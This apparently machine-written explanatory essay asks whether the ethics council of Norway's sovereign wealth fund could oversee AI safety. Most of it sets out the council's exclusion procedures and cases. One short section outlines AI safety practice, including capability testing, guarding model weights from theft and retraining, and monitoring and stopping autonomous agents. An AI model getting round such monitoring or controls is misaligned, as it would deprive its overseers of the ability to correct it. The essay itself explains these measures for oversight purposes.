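# Could the Ethics Council of a Public Investment Fund Oversee AI Safety?

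## What are the fund, its Council on Ethics and AI safety oversight?

The Government Pension Fund Global, which Norwegians usually call the Oil Fund, is where the Norwegian state saves its income from oil and gas. It is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, or state-owned investment fund. Since 2004 it has had a Council on Ethics, an independent body that assesses companies in the fund against ethical rules. Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) are now among the fund's largest holdings. Could a body like the Council also judge how safely those companies develop AI, and get them to do it more safely?

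### Where the money comes from

Norway created the fund after it discovered oil in the North Sea. Norges Bank Investment Management's *About the fund* explains that the fund was meant to shield the economy from ups and downs in oil revenue and to save for later generations. Each year the state's net cash flow from petroleum goes into the fund, and the government withdraws money to cover spending that its other income does not pay for. A fiscal guideline ties these withdrawals, over time, to the real return that the Ministry of Finance expects the fund to earn, currently 3 percent a year. Transfers from the fund pay for about 27 percent of the central government budget in 2026, according to the *Executive summary* of the Norwegian government's latest white paper on the fund.

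On 30 September 2026 the fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner (NRK, *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal*, 2026), or about 2.3 trillion dollars (Jornal Económico, *Noruega*, 2026). *Ekspertrådet for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (Ulltveit-Moe, Andreassen and Dahlquist, 2026) puts the fund at 4.8 times the yearly output of Norway's mainland economy.

Most of the fund's money came from investment returns rather than directly from oil. According to the half-year accounts in Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments*, the state paid in 6,285 billion kroner and took out 687 billion between the first deposit in 1996 and the end of June 2026, while the investments earned 15,210 billion. Norwegian public finances therefore depend heavily on foreign markets and exchange rates. In the third quarter of 2026 the fund's value fell by 670 billion kroner, about as much as the 3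 percent guideline would let the government spend in a year.

### Why it owns a little of almost everything

The fund invests only abroad to avoid overheating the Norwegian economy. About 72 percent of the fund is in shares and most of the rest is in bonds, with small amounts in property and renewable energy.

The fund buys most of its shares by staying close to a benchmark index rather than choosing them one by one. The Ministry of Finance sets this index, which is a list of securities with a weight for each. Companies with a larger market value get a larger weight, with some adjustment by country. At the end of 2025 the share part of the index covered 7,397 listed companies in 44 countries, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Benchmark index*, and the United States made up 54 percent of it. The fund's managers may depart only moderately from the index. About 97 percent of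 the fund's value comes from the state's deposits and the return on the benchmark.

This follows ordinary portfolio theory. An investor who spreads money over thousands of companies loses little when one of them fails, and copying an index is cheap. Running the fund cost 0.038 percent of its value in 2025. The fund holds small stakes in about 7,100 companies and owns, on average, 1.5 percent of every listed company in the world.

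Index investing also made Norway a large owner of AI companies without anyone having to single out AI as an investment. When a company's share price rises, its weight in the index and in the fund rises too. Norges Bank Investment Management's *The fund* lists the chipmaker Nvidia first among the top holdings for 30 June 2026, at 612 billion kroner. Alphabet, which owns Google, stood at 499 billion, Microsoft at 347 billion, Amazon at 315 billion and Meta at 169 billion. Together, these five companies made up more than 8 percent of the fund.

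### Who decides what

The Storting, Norway's parliament, passed the Government Pension Fund Act and endorses the main choices about risk, return and responsible investment. The Ministry of Finance is formally responsible for the fund. It writes the management mandate, sets the benchmark index and adopts the ethical guidelines.

Norges Bank, the central bank, manages the fund under that mandate. Its Executive Board consists of the governor, two deputy governors and six external members, and the government appoints all nine. The board decides whether to exclude a company on ethical grounds. The law requires no particular expertise of its members, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Governance framework*, although the ministry has said that the board's composition may lean towards investment management, risk control and insight into responsible investment. The board leaves daily management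 to Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), an organisation of 676 people with offices in Oslo, London, New York and Singapore. NBIM buys and sells the shares. It also practises active ownership, which means influencing a company while holding its shares, by talking to its management, voting at shareholder meetings and sometimes filing proposals there.

Politicians deliberately stay out of individual investment decisions. The Norwegian government insists that the fund is not a tool for any policy other than long-term saving, and warns that foreigners may still mistake the fund's choices for Norwegian foreign policy.

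The Council on Ethics is outside this chain of command. The government established it by royal decree on 19 November 2004, and the Ministry of Finance appoints its members. A secretariat prepares the cases. The Council evaluates "whether investments in specified companies are inconsistent with the ethical guidelines", according to the Ministry of Finance's *The Council on Ethics*. Some of the criteria in those guidelines concern a company's products, such as tobacco or certain weapons, and others concern its conduct, such as contributing to serious human rights abuses. The Council gives advice but does not make the decisions, as it explains on its website. Under the system Norway used until 2025, it could advise Norges Bank to exclude a company or place it under observation. Exclusion was a public decision that the fund may not hold the company's securities, and observation was a public form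 of monitoring.

Since 7 November 2025, interim guidelines have suspended the Council's power to recommend excluding companies or placing them under observation. It now only informs Norges Bank of companies that the bank might engage with as an owner. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reported that a government-appointed committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, proposed a permanent reform on 15 October 2026, and that a public consultation comes before the government's own proposal.

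### Two ethical aims that can collide

The fund's official view of ethics includes a duty to earn money as well as a duty to avoid certain companies, though people outside Norway often equate its ethics with its list of banned companies. *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), gives the Gjedrem committee's wording of the two obligations. As a responsible financial investor, the fund should contribute to the welfare of present and future generations. It should also try not to own companies that carry "an unacceptable risk" of committing grave ethical violations or contributing to violations by others.

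When the fund sells a company on ethical grounds, it reinvests the money in other companies, so the financial effect is the difference between the return on the company it sold and the return on the replacements. For a small mining company among 7,100 holdings, that difference is hard to detect. For Alphabet, it could be large. If the fund had sold its 499 billion kroner of Alphabet shares and Alphabet had then beaten the replacements by 20 percentage points in a year, the fund would have missed about 100 billion kroner. If Alphabet had lagged by the same margin, the fund would have gained as much. Nobody can know in advance which will happen. The ministry is concerned that a narrower portfolio may carry more risk without a higher expected return.

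Both aims appeared in the October 2026 dispute over nuclear weapons. The Gjedrem committee had proposed letting the fund invest in some companies that make nuclear weapons for Norway's allies. Hans Andreas Limi of the right-wing Progress Party welcomed the proposal because he sees the fund as a way to secure the welfare of children and grandchildren, not as an instrument of foreign policy. Fawzi Warsame, who leads the Labour Party's youth organisation, objected: "We can't rely on earning money at the risk of wiping out humanity."

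The governor of Norges Bank, Ida Wolden Bache, also said in February 2026 that the fund faces conflicting expectations at home and abroad, according to Reuters' *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad* (2026). On the day the Gjedrem committee delivered its proposals, Tveitdal (2026) reported in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* that the committee wants to allow financial considerations to override ethical ones, which would partly rank the fund's aims.

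Cecilie Hellestveit, an expert in international law who sat on the Council for eleven years and left when its work was put on hold, doubts that the aims conflict much in practice. She argues that the old model was good business as well as good ethics. Yttredal (2026), in *Hvorfor bytte ut et vinnerlag?*, interviewed her about a pamphlet she wrote defending that model. She may well be right about the companies the fund has excluded so far, but we cannot tell from them what would happen if the next candidate for exclusion made up 2 percent of the fund, as Alphabet does.

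### What AI safety practice covers

AI safety is the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse by people or by acting in ways nobody intended. Inside a company that builds AI, much of this work is fairly concrete.

AI safety oversight includes testing for dangerous capabilities. Before release, and often during training, the AI company's staff or outside specialists check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or carry out long tasks without supervision. They give it realistic problems and measure how far it gets. A poor score is harder to interpret than a good one, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to draw it out.

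If a model has a dangerous ability, the developer needs safeguards. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter questions and answers, watch for suspicious accounts, or give the full model only to vetted customers. All of these fail if someone steals the model. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file can run it without the filters and train it to stop refusing. So developers also have to guard the weights against criminals, foreign intelligence services and their own employees.

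Incident reporting means recording the things that still go wrong and telling those who need to know, whether authorities, other developers or the public. Finally, developers have to keep control of autonomous systems. Companies increasingly use AI models as agents, which write and run code, operate other software and work on a task for hours with little human supervision. To stay in control, a developer limits what an agent can access, monitors what it does, requires human approval for risky steps and makes sure someone can stop it.

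The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models are called frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards each one requires. A framework might provide, for example, that if a model can give a novice real help towards building a biological weapon, the company will not release it without strong filters and tighter protection of its weights. The company generally writes this policy itself, runs many of the tests, decides whether a model has a dangerous capability, and can rewrite the policy later. This is why there is interest in having someone outside the company check.

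### What an oversight body does

An oversight body, in the sense that matters for the fund, performs four functions:

1. It has a standard, a statement of what conduct is acceptable that is clear enough to apply to a particular company.
2. It obtains information about what the company actually does, including things that the company would prefer to keep to itself.
3. It reaches a judgement by comparing the information with the standard.
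4. It makes the judgement matter, so that a company which falls short has a reason to change.

A restaurant inspector has a hygiene code, the right to enter the kitchen, the training to tell a dirty kitchen from an untidy one, and the power to close the restaurant. A food critic may judge the restaurant more harshly, but she sees only the dining room. If the inspector could look everywhere but had no power to close the restaurant, the cooks would soon ignore him.

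In Norway, no single institution performs all four functions for the fund. The Ministry of Finance writes the standard, and the Council gathers information and judges. Norges Bank acts on the Council's judgement, through exclusion under the old rules and through active ownership alone under the interim ones. Whether the Council could oversee AI safety therefore depends partly on the ministry and the bank. A sound judgement would achieve little if the ministry's criteria did not cover the conduct, or if the bank did not act.

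The ethical guidelines also differ in purpose from AI safety oversight. They are meant to keep Norway from owning companies that carry an unacceptable risk of serious wrongdoing, while oversight is meant to change what AI developers do. If the fund sold all its shares in a reckless AI company, it would have fully met its duty to avoid that company, but the company could go on as before.

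## How does a company come to be observed or excluded?

From January 2015 to November 2025, Norway had one procedure for deciding which companies the fund could not own for ethical reasons. The rules are in the Ministry of Finance's *Guidelines for Observation and Exclusion of companies from the Government Pension Fund* (2022).

### The criteria

The guidelines contain product-based and conduct-based criteria. The conduct-based criteria require an "unacceptable risk" that the company contributes to or is responsible for a violation. The table lists all the criteria and how many companies remained excluded under each at the end of 2025, counted from the lists in the Council on Ethics' *Observation and exclusion of companies*.

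| Criterion | Companies excluded |
|---|---|
| **Product-based** | |
| Weapons that violate humanitarian principles in normal use, or their key components: biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, fragments that X-rays cannot detect, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions | 16 |
| Tobacco | 19 |
| Cannabis for recreational use | 4 |
| Thermal coal: at least 30 percent of income or operations, more than 20 million tonnes mined a year, or capacity to generate more than 10,000 megawatts from it | 65 |
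| **Conduct-based** | |
| Serious or systematic human rights violations | 10 |
| Serious violations of individuals' rights in war or conflict | 21 |
| Selling weapons to states at war that seriously and systematically break the rules on the conduct of hostilities with them | 2 |
| Selling weapons or military equipment to states whose government bonds are off limits to the fund | 1 |
| Severe environmental damage | 27 |
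| Unacceptable greenhouse gas emissions across the whole company | 4 |
| Gross corruption or other serious financial crime | 4 |
| Other particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms | 3 |
| Environmental damage and human rights violations together | 4 |

The ministry added criteria for coal and greenhouse gas emissions in 2016. In 2021 it added criteria for cannabis and for weapons sales to warring states, and widened the corruption criterion to cover other financial crime such as money laundering.

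### "Shall" and "may"

Under the guidelines, the fund "shall" not own companies that make weapons, tobacco or cannabis, while companies "may" be excluded for their conduct. Norges Bank could therefore decide to keep a company that met a conduct-based criterion.

The Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025* gives two reasons for the difference. Norway's policy was to prefer engagement, or active ownership, for companies that behaved badly. The fund also owned thousands of companies, with suppliers and customers all over the world, so it was unrealistic to find and assess every company whose conduct might fall under the criteria. A rule that the fund must sell all such companies would have been impossible to apply evenly.

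Exclusions based on products are easier to decide. Politicians had already decided that the fund should not own tobacco companies, for example, so the Council only had to find out which companies make it. This still takes some work, because the fund holds far more companies than most investors with ethical rules, and commercial screening services may not cover them all.

Nuclear weapons required more judgement. A nuclear weapon has hundreds of specially made components, and excluding the maker of every one would have been far-reaching and very hard. In 2017 the Council hired a nuclear weapons expert to help it decide which components were "key". It had not regarded submarines and other delivery systems as sufficient grounds for exclusion, but the 2021 revision included them. So even an almost automatic rule requires someone to decide what it covers.

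Coal is an exception among the product-based criteria because exclusion is optional. Norges Bank may exclude or observe a mining company or power producer above the thresholds, and it must consider the company's plans to move away from coal. It can make these decisions without advice from the Council. Since 2022 it has also been able to act alone on greenhouse gas emissions, and the Council has stopped handling that criterion.

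### How the Council chose its cases

The Council used two outside monitoring services to search the media and public databases, one for products and the other for conduct. The secretariat watched specialised sources on corruption, weapons sales and conflict areas, and took tips from organisations and individuals. Norges Bank could also ask the Council to look at a company.

The Council on Ethics' *Principles for the selection of companies subject to further assessment* describes an earlier stage of the Council's work, when a monthly news report normally contained 60 to 70 cases. Many were old stories still in the press, and only two to four needed closer examination.

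News searches also miss abuses that nobody reports. For example, poor working conditions are often socially accepted, so the media may not cover them. To find such cases, the Council picked sectors or countries where the risk was high and surveyed the fund's companies there. In 2024 it commissioned two reports on countries where migrant workers were at risk. In 2025 it reviewed casino companies for money laundering and began inspecting shoe factories.

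The secretariat assessed each case first. According to the Council on Ethics' *Selected issues*, staff considered how serious and extensive the violation was, how closely the company was linked to it and how likely it was to continue. The five Council members then decided whether to investigate further. They pursued every product case, but only the conduct cases where the risk of serious violations seemed greatest.

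This choice gave the Council a good deal of power. It could start cases on its own initiative, and the guidelines required it to work independently of the ministry and the bank. But it had to publish its principles for selecting companies and send the ministry a yearly plan of its priorities.

### The investigation and the company's reply

Once the Council decided to proceed, the secretariat spoke to experts, read public sources and sometimes hired consultants to inspect a factory or study environmental damage. It often compared several companies in the same industry or country to see whether one was worse than the others or all of them had the same problem.

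Early in the process, the secretariat sent the company questions and explained what might become grounds for exclusion or observation. Norges Bank alerted companies it already knew well and could contact those the Council had failed to reach. The bank's staff could also attend the Council's meetings with companies.

The Council could gather whatever information it considered necessary, but the guidelines gave it no power to force a company to answer. Some companies sent a lot of material and others never replied. A company's silence did not end its case, and the Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025* states that a failure to respond may increase the ethical risk.

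In a conduct case, the company also had a right to comment on a draft recommendation. Many companies then sent more information, and some asked for a meeting. The Council met about 125 companies between 2015 and 2025, mostly because the companies wanted to meet.

Some companies told the Council that they had changed their operations, often after reading a draft that recommended their exclusion. The Council could then monitor them quietly or recommend observation. It could also drop a case at any stage, for instance because the company had stopped the activity or the fund had sold its shares for unrelated reasons.

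A company could not block a recommendation by disputing it. Eramet, a mining company listed in Paris, had a chance to respond and denied that uncontacted Indigenous people lived in or near the area of its nickel mine in Indonesia. The Council gave more weight to earlier surveys that had found them there, and recommended exclusion in March 2025. Norges Bank agreed and published its decision that September.

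### What Norges Bank could do with the advice

The Council sent its final recommendation, with its reasons, to Norges Bank. An Ownership Committee of one deputy governor and two external members of the Executive Board prepares the board's work on responsible investment. NBIM assists the committee, according to Norges Bank's *Mandate for the Executive Board’s working committee* (2015).

The Executive Board could consider how likely further violations were, how severe they were and how closely the company was connected to them. It could also look at the company's wider operations, including its governance and whether it had helped the people it harmed. These factors overlap heavily with the Council's own, so the board could in principle have reopened the whole case.

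In one notice, *Decision on exclusion of companies from the Government Pension Fund Global*, Norges Bank's board said that it had not independently assessed every aspect of the recommendation but was satisfied that the company met the criteria. It had also considered other measures and found them unsuitable.

The board had to consider those other measures before it excluded or observed any company. If it thought the fund could reduce the risk by using its rights as an owner, it could engage with the company and keep the shares. It did this in May 2025 with two mining companies, Rio Tinto and South32, after the Council had recommended excluding both for environmental damage. Whenever the bank departed from the Council's advice, it had to explain why.

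The Council could not recommend engagement. It could advise only exclusion, observation or an end to either, because only the bank exercises the fund's rights as a shareholder, including voting. This makes some sense, since the bank may already be talking to the same company about other matters, and an adviser that told it how to conduct those talks would be taking over part of its job as an investor.

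But the arrangement also meant that the Council could not recommend engagement, even when that might have suited a case best. If its members thought a company was dangerous but open to persuasion, the closest they could come was to recommend observation. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) instead directed all the Council's new cases towards possible engagement.

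### How observation worked

Norges Bank could place a company under observation if it was unclear whether there were grounds for exclusion, or how the situation would develop. It could also do so when it found observation "expedient for other reasons", which gave it wide discretion. The fund kept its shares in the company, and the company's name went on a public list.

Observation normally lasted four years, though the bank could shorten or extend it. The Council followed the company and wrote at least one report to the bank, with the first due within two years. The company could comment on a draft. At the end, the Council recommended either removing the company from the list or excluding it, unless the case needed more time.

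The Italian shipbuilder Fincantieri was put on the observation list in February 2025. Legal proceedings had shown that subcontractors at its Italian shipyards had exploited several thousand workers, many of them immigrants whose residence permits depended on their jobs. The Council concluded that Fincantieri contributed to the abuses because they happened at shipyards it controlled. Even so, the Council recommended observing the company and reassessing it later.

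Twelve observations ended between 2015 and 2025. In ten cases the Council no longer considered the risk unacceptable, and in the other two the bank excluded the company. The Council often recommended observation because it was in doubt, so some of those ten companies might have improved without being observed.

### Sale, publication and the way back

After Norges Bank decided to exclude a company, NBIM sold all the fund's shares and bonds in it, which could take months. The bank announced the decision only after the sale was complete, which presumably kept other traders from selling ahead of the fund. The Council published its recommendation at the same time, even if the bank had decided differently, so anyone could compare the two.

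Exclusion had no fixed term. The Council on Ethics reviewed the excluded companies every year, and a company could ask for a new assessment whenever it had evidence of change. It had to prove that it had changed in practice, not just present strategies or plans. A tobacco company could simply stop making tobacco. Conduct cases were harder, because a company might close the factory where an accident happened while running others that were just as dangerous. The Council therefore also looked at the company's systems for preventing new violations and at what it had done to repair the damage.

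To bring the company back, the Council then recommended that Norges Bank revoke the exclusion, and the bank decided whether to do so. The Ministry of Finance chose when to put the shares back into the benchmark index, and the bank chose whether and when to buy them. Norges Bank's *Decision to revoke exclusions of companies from the Government Pension Fund Global* reports that the American retailer Walmart returned this way after its exclusion in 2006 over human rights violations.

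Some companies faced exclusion again after being readmitted. The same decision readmitted Rio Tinto, which the fund had excluded in 2008 over a mine in Indonesia, because the company had agreed to sell its stake. By November 2024 the Council wanted it excluded again. General Dynamics, an American weapons maker, was readmitted after it stopped making cluster munitions, but at the end of 2025 it was on the exclusion list for nuclear weapons.

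### Selling a company for financial reasons

The fund also sells its shares in companies over social and environmental problems without excluding them. NBIM makes these risk-based divestments when it thinks a company's poor handling of such problems may lower the company's long-term value. The Council plays no part, and the ethical criteria do not apply.

In *What is a risk-based divestment?*, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) describes these divestments as a last resort after dialogue and voting. NBIM may sell if the company has no credible plans to reduce its risks, other methods are unlikely to work and the investment is relatively small. The size condition makes this approach ill-suited to Alphabet or Microsoft, in which the fund has hundreds of billions of kroner invested.

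Exclusions and risk-based divestments are also accounted for differently. The ministry removes an excluded company from the benchmark index, so the fund's managers do not depart from the index by not holding it. A risk-based divestment leaves the company in the index, so it uses up part of NBIM's limited room to depart from the index, and any gain or loss counts towards the managers' results.

NBIM publishes its general criteria but not the names of the companies it sells this way. A company may never learn that its safety record or treatment of workers was the reason for the sale, and the public can't tell whether NBIM has judged two similar companies alike. An exclusion, by contrast, gives both the company and the public a written argument they can dispute.

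NBIM has used risk-based divestment more often than the bank has used ethical exclusion. It made 633 such decisions between 2012 and 2025, and reversed 39. In 2025 it divested from 58 companies, while the bank excluded 10 on the Council's advice. NBIM estimates that its risk-based divestments have earned the fund about 12 billion kroner since 2012, which is very little for a fund of this size.

### What came of the cases

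The Council assessed more than 1,000 cases between 2015 and 2025. On its advice, Norges Bank excluded 88 companies from 22 countries. Thirteen of these exclusions resulted from changes in the guidelines. The bank also placed 23 companies under observation and followed up 10 through engagement. Over the same period, it revoked 20 exclusions.

A fair estimate is that about one case in ten led to an exclusion, observation or engagement. There were 121 of these measures in more than 1,000 cases, or at most about 12 percent. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because the two companies that went from observation to exclusion are counted twice. The estimate is rough because one case can cover several companies and one company can appear in several cases.

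The Council opened 261 cases in 2025. By the end of the year, it had closed 174 of them without sending the bank a recommendation or a risk assessment. Eight had led to a recommendation to exclude, and the final number may be higher because some of the other cases were still open.

When the Council recommended exclusion, the bank usually agreed. It chose observation instead for 7 companies, and some of the 10 engagement cases also began as recommendations to exclude. The bank therefore excluded between about 84 percent (if all 10 did) and about 93 percent (if none did) of the companies the Council recommended excluding. A company's best chance of staying in the fund came earlier, while the Council was still deciding whether to recommend exclusion.

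These totals leave out companies excluded or observed under the coal criterion. At the end of 2025 Norges Bank had excluded 65 companies under that criterion and was observing another 11, all without the Council's advice. Coal accounts for more exclusions than any other criterion. The fund as a whole had excluded 180 companies, 115 of them on the Council's advice.

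## How much proof does the Council need, and of what?

In a conduct case, the Council has to find an unacceptable risk, meaning a sufficiently high risk that the company contributes to, or is responsible for, serious violations of ethical norms now or in the future. It does not have to prove that the company has broken the law. The interim guidelines kept the unacceptable-risk test, and the Council intends to use the same threshold for its reports to Norges Bank as it once used for recommending exclusion or observation.

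### A judgement about the future

A criminal court convicts only if the prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. Both kinds of court judge past events, whereas the Council mainly assesses the risk of future violations. Nobody has told it how probable a violation must be before the risk becomes unacceptable.

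It can make sense to act on a probability well below one half. Suppose that ten companies each have a 30 percent chance of helping a government torture people next year. An investor who owns all ten should expect about three of them to do it, and if the risks are independent, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one will. An investor who wants to avoid owning such companies could reasonably sell all ten, even though about seven of them would have done nothing wrong. A criminal court should not convict people on such odds, but an investor can more easily defend selling, because no company has a right to Norway's money. The guidelines contain no figure like 30 percent, so the Council's members have to decide for themselves how much risk is too much.

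Because the test concerns the future, proof of past wrongdoing is not enough. Toronto-Dominion Bank paid a record fine in the United States in 2024, after an investigation into the laundering of drug money. The Council on Ethics thought the failings in the bank's culture would take a long time to fix, but it recommended only observation. It recommends observation more often in financial crime cases than in others, partly because heavy penalties from the authorities can make a company improve. The Council also investigated companies that had sold weapons used in the war in Gaza. It did not recommend excluding any of them, in some cases because the deliveries had stopped.

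A company's history still counts as evidence of what it will do next. According to the Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2008* (2017), the Council stood by its advice to exclude the German engineering group Siemens for corruption because the company had confessed only after others exposed it, and had started each clean-up only under pressure.

Some critics want a company's past conduct to count for much more. Shadow World Investigations, a group that investigates corruption in the arms trade, argued that companies' compliance programmes are a poor guide to whether they will pay bribes again. According to the Norwegian government's summary of its submission to a review of the guidelines, the group wanted the fund to exclude any company systematically involved in corruption over the past eight years. Such a rule would be easy to apply, and no company could escape it by writing a new code of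 conduct. But it would exclude a company that had replaced its managers and stopped paying bribes. It would also be of little use against new kinds of harm, such as those people fear from AI, because there would be no eight-year record to consult.

The Council is stricter about facts than about predictions. The Council on Ethics' *Consultation NOU 2020* (2020), a letter to the Ministry of Finance, states that the Council can consider excluding a company for corruption only if the company's involvement is well documented. Companies that pay bribes work hard to hide them, and whether anyone finds out may be pure chance. By the time of the letter, the fund had excluded only two companies for corruption, although many more had been involved in it.

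### What the Council weighs

The Council judges a case by the same factors it uses to choose cases: how serious and extensive the violation is, how closely the company is connected to it, and how likely it is to happen again. It also considers what the company did to prevent the violation. Seriousness depends partly on whether the victims are especially vulnerable and whether anyone can repair the harm. A river that may stay poisoned for decades is harder to put right than withheld wages, which an employer can pay back.

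These factors have no fixed weights, and a lot of one can make up for a lack of another. In 2019 the Norwegian government appointed a committee led by Ola Mestad, a law professor, to review the guidelines. *Values and Responsibility* (2020), the English summary of the committee's report, explains that a company directly responsible for a violation may be excluded for something less serious than a company that contributes to someone else's violation. The committee wanted the overall threshold to stay high because exclusion publicly shames a company and the fund loses an investment opportunity.

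### When someone else does the harm

Many of the Council's hardest cases concern companies that help others do harm. A mining company that pollutes a river is plainly responsible for the pollution. It is harder to say what a company is responsible for when it lends money to the mine or sells equipment to an army.

Two committees have tried to define the word "contributes" in the guidelines. The Graver committee, whose 2003 report led to the first guidelines, held that an investor is complicit only if the harm was reasonably foreseeable and had a systematic or causal link to the company's operations. The Mestad committee later clarified that contributing has its everyday meaning and does not require criminal complicity. A company can contribute even if its help was not necessary. The committee's full report, the Norwegian government's *Verdier og ansvar* (2020), repeats the previous committee's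 comparison to someone who holds the door open for a bank robber and shares the guilt even if the robber could easily have opened it himself.

The deciding factor is how close the company is to the violation. A company can become close by causing, facilitating or encouraging a business partner's violation, whether through action or inaction. The committee added that less closeness may be enough when the violation is especially grave and foreseeable. This is fairly intuitive. A shopkeeper who sells a hammer to a stranger has not contributed to the murder the stranger commits with it, but we would judge the sale very differently if the stranger had announced his plan beforehand.

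The committee worked through the example of a hydropower dam that destroys nature or drives people from their homes. The owner has the main responsibility because it ordered the project. The firm that designs and builds the dam is also directly involved, and must check for itself that someone has examined and reduced the harm. The companies that supply cement, steel and turbines contribute to varying degrees, depending on how important their part is, how much care we can reasonably expect of them and whether they could foresee the harm.

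A bank that finances the dam is more closely involved in it than a bank that lends the owner money for general use. The bank financing the dam knows the plans and can put conditions into the loan, for example that the owner must assess the damage and set up a way for local people to complain. Failing to set such conditions counts against it. Some dams would do serious harm however carefully the owner built them, and the bank's only good choice is to refuse to finance those. The bank is even more closely involved if the owner would struggle to find the money elsewhere.

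The committee applied similar reasoning to supply chains. A company may contribute to child labour if it buys large amounts of a product that is often made with child labour and has done nothing to investigate or prevent it. In practice, most of the supply chains the Council had assessed by 2020 had at most two links, and the buyer usually had some control over production.

In war and conflict cases, the Council on Ethics considers how important a company's activities are to the violation, whether its deliveries are regular or sporadic, and whether it has adapted its products for the conflict. These questions came up in 2025 over Caterpillar, an American company whose bulldozers were modified for military use and then used to destroy Palestinian property.

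The sliding scale is sensible, but it leaves much to the Council's judgement. The committee did not say how grave a violation has to be before a distant supplier becomes close enough, and it probably couldn't have. The OECD and the UN distinguish between companies that cause harm, contribute to it or only have a business link to it, but the Council can't simply adopt their standards because the committee insisted that the fund's concept of contribution is independent of theirs. That may change, since finance minister Jens Stoltenberg has told the country's trade union confederation that the ethical framework from 2027 will build on the UN and OECD standards, according to LO (2026).

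### Where the evidence comes from

The Council uses news searches and tips to decide where to look, but they rarely settle a case. To establish what is happening in a war, it wants a wide range of sources, such as reports to the UN Security Council, the findings of UN investigators, court papers and the annual reports of the Red Cross. For corruption, it keeps a register of companies facing several serious allegations, which it sorts by industry and ranks by risk. To investigate working conditions, it often pays consultants to interview employees.

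The Council does not accept a claim just because a respectable organisation has published it. Campaign groups and the UN's human rights office have compiled lists of companies that do business in Israeli settlements in the West Bank. The Council found the lists useful, but it could not confirm that some companies did the business in question, and others had links to the settlements that were too distant or had ended. The Council also checks claims by comparing several companies in the same industry and through the company's right to comment on a draft.

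The information services that the Council on Ethics uses have grown considerably since 2015. They pick up information in several languages, and many databases cover more companies. But the Council is unsure whether the underlying information has grown or improved. In some countries the press has become less free, and journalists, consultants and campaigners are less safe. Social media fill part of the gap, but no editor checks the posts. The Council expects AI to make information easier to gather and easier to fake.

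Coverage is uneven too. More than half of the fund's companies are based in Asia, but they make up only 18 percent of the value of its shares. Most investors care more about large Western companies, so the monitoring services concentrate on those. Alphabet or Microsoft is therefore easier to follow than a small Indonesian mining company, at least on matters that reach the press.

### When a company will not answer

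A recommendation normally has to rest on documented facts about the particular company. A lack of information from the company is not enough on its own. But the Mestad committee accepted that if the risk of gross violations is already high enough, a lack of information can help make it unacceptable, especially if the company is unwilling to answer.

A company with good safeguards usually gains by describing them, so a refusal is evidence, though weak, that it has none. A company may also stay silent to protect trade secrets or its customers, or because its government forbids it to speak. The committee acknowledged that the reasons for silence vary.

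The Council on Ethics agreed with the committee, and thought that a lack of cooperation mattered more in 2020 than it had ten years earlier, because the fund had spread to more countries, the risk of violations had grown and other sources of information had become scarcer. It was thinking of repressive countries, where the press and campaign groups often can't document abuses, and of secretive industries such as defence and high technology, including surveillance. For companies based in repressive countries, it supported a slightly lower requirement for documentation, with more weight on the general risk in the country and industry.

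The Council had already taken a similar approach to ship scrapping. Some shipping companies send old vessels to Bangladesh and Pakistan, where workers break them up on open beaches in dangerous and polluting conditions. The Council believes that nobody there does this acceptably, so once it knows that a company sends ships to these beaches, it does not need to investigate the particular yard. It mostly asks the company whether it plans to continue.

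This saves a lot of work, but it is fair only if the practice really is bad everywhere. The committee therefore wanted to limit this risk-based reasoning to exceptional cases and authoritative sources, and it did not let the Council recommend excluding a whole industry or group of companies.

### The case against Cognyte

Cognyte is an Israeli company that sells surveillance software, mostly to governments. Its customers work in secret, so the Council had to build its case almost entirely from what others had found out. The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to exclude Cognyte Software Ltd from investment* (2022) sets out the reasoning. The fund owned 0.87 percent of the company at the time, worth 79 million kroner.

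Cognyte was part of Verint until 2021, and many of the allegations concerned Verint. Amnesty International said it had seen documents showing that a telecommunications company in South Sudan paid Verint at least $762,236 between 2015 and 2017 at the authorities' request. The country's security service had been accused of torture and murder. UN experts wrote in 2016 that interception equipment from Israel had made the service much better at finding people and detaining them illegally, but they did not name the supplier.

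The Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported in 2018 that Verint had also sold its systems to Azerbaijan. One man with experience of the systems said he had been asked there how to find out people's sexual inclinations through Facebook. According to the newspaper's sources, the systems were used in Indonesia to map gay rights activists and watch religious minorities.

The most recent evidence came from Facebook's owner, Meta, which reported in December 2021 that Cognyte had created fake profiles on Meta's platforms to trick people and collect information about them. The targets included journalists and politicians around the world. Meta deleted about 100 accounts.

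The Council and Cognyte wrote to each other for almost a year. Cognyte said that it respected human rights, obeyed the law and helped to prevent crime and terrorism, but that it could not comment on specific allegations. It told the Council that Meta had not taken "any actions against Cognyte", but did not answer when the Council asked whether Meta had warned it, banned it or deleted accounts. In its own annual report, Cognyte acknowledged that Meta had found it in breach of the platforms' terms, and it discussed human rights mainly as a danger to its reputation.

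The Council got from this material to Cognyte's responsibility in several steps:

1. Verint's record was relevant because Cognyte had taken over the whole surveillance business, including its staff and customers. About 90 percent of Cognyte's revenue came from existing customers.
2. The software could make governments much better at watching people, and might therefore have enabled serious abuses. The Council saw no contradiction between this and Cognyte's claim that the software also helped to stop criminals.
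3. Cognyte worked closely with its customers. It tailored the software to them, trained their staff and maintained the systems.
4. Cognyte must have known about the terrible human rights records of some customers, and could foresee that they would spy on opponents and minorities.
5. The abuses might well continue. Meta's findings were only six months old, and Cognyte had given "only superficial answers" about how it would avoid contributing to more of them.

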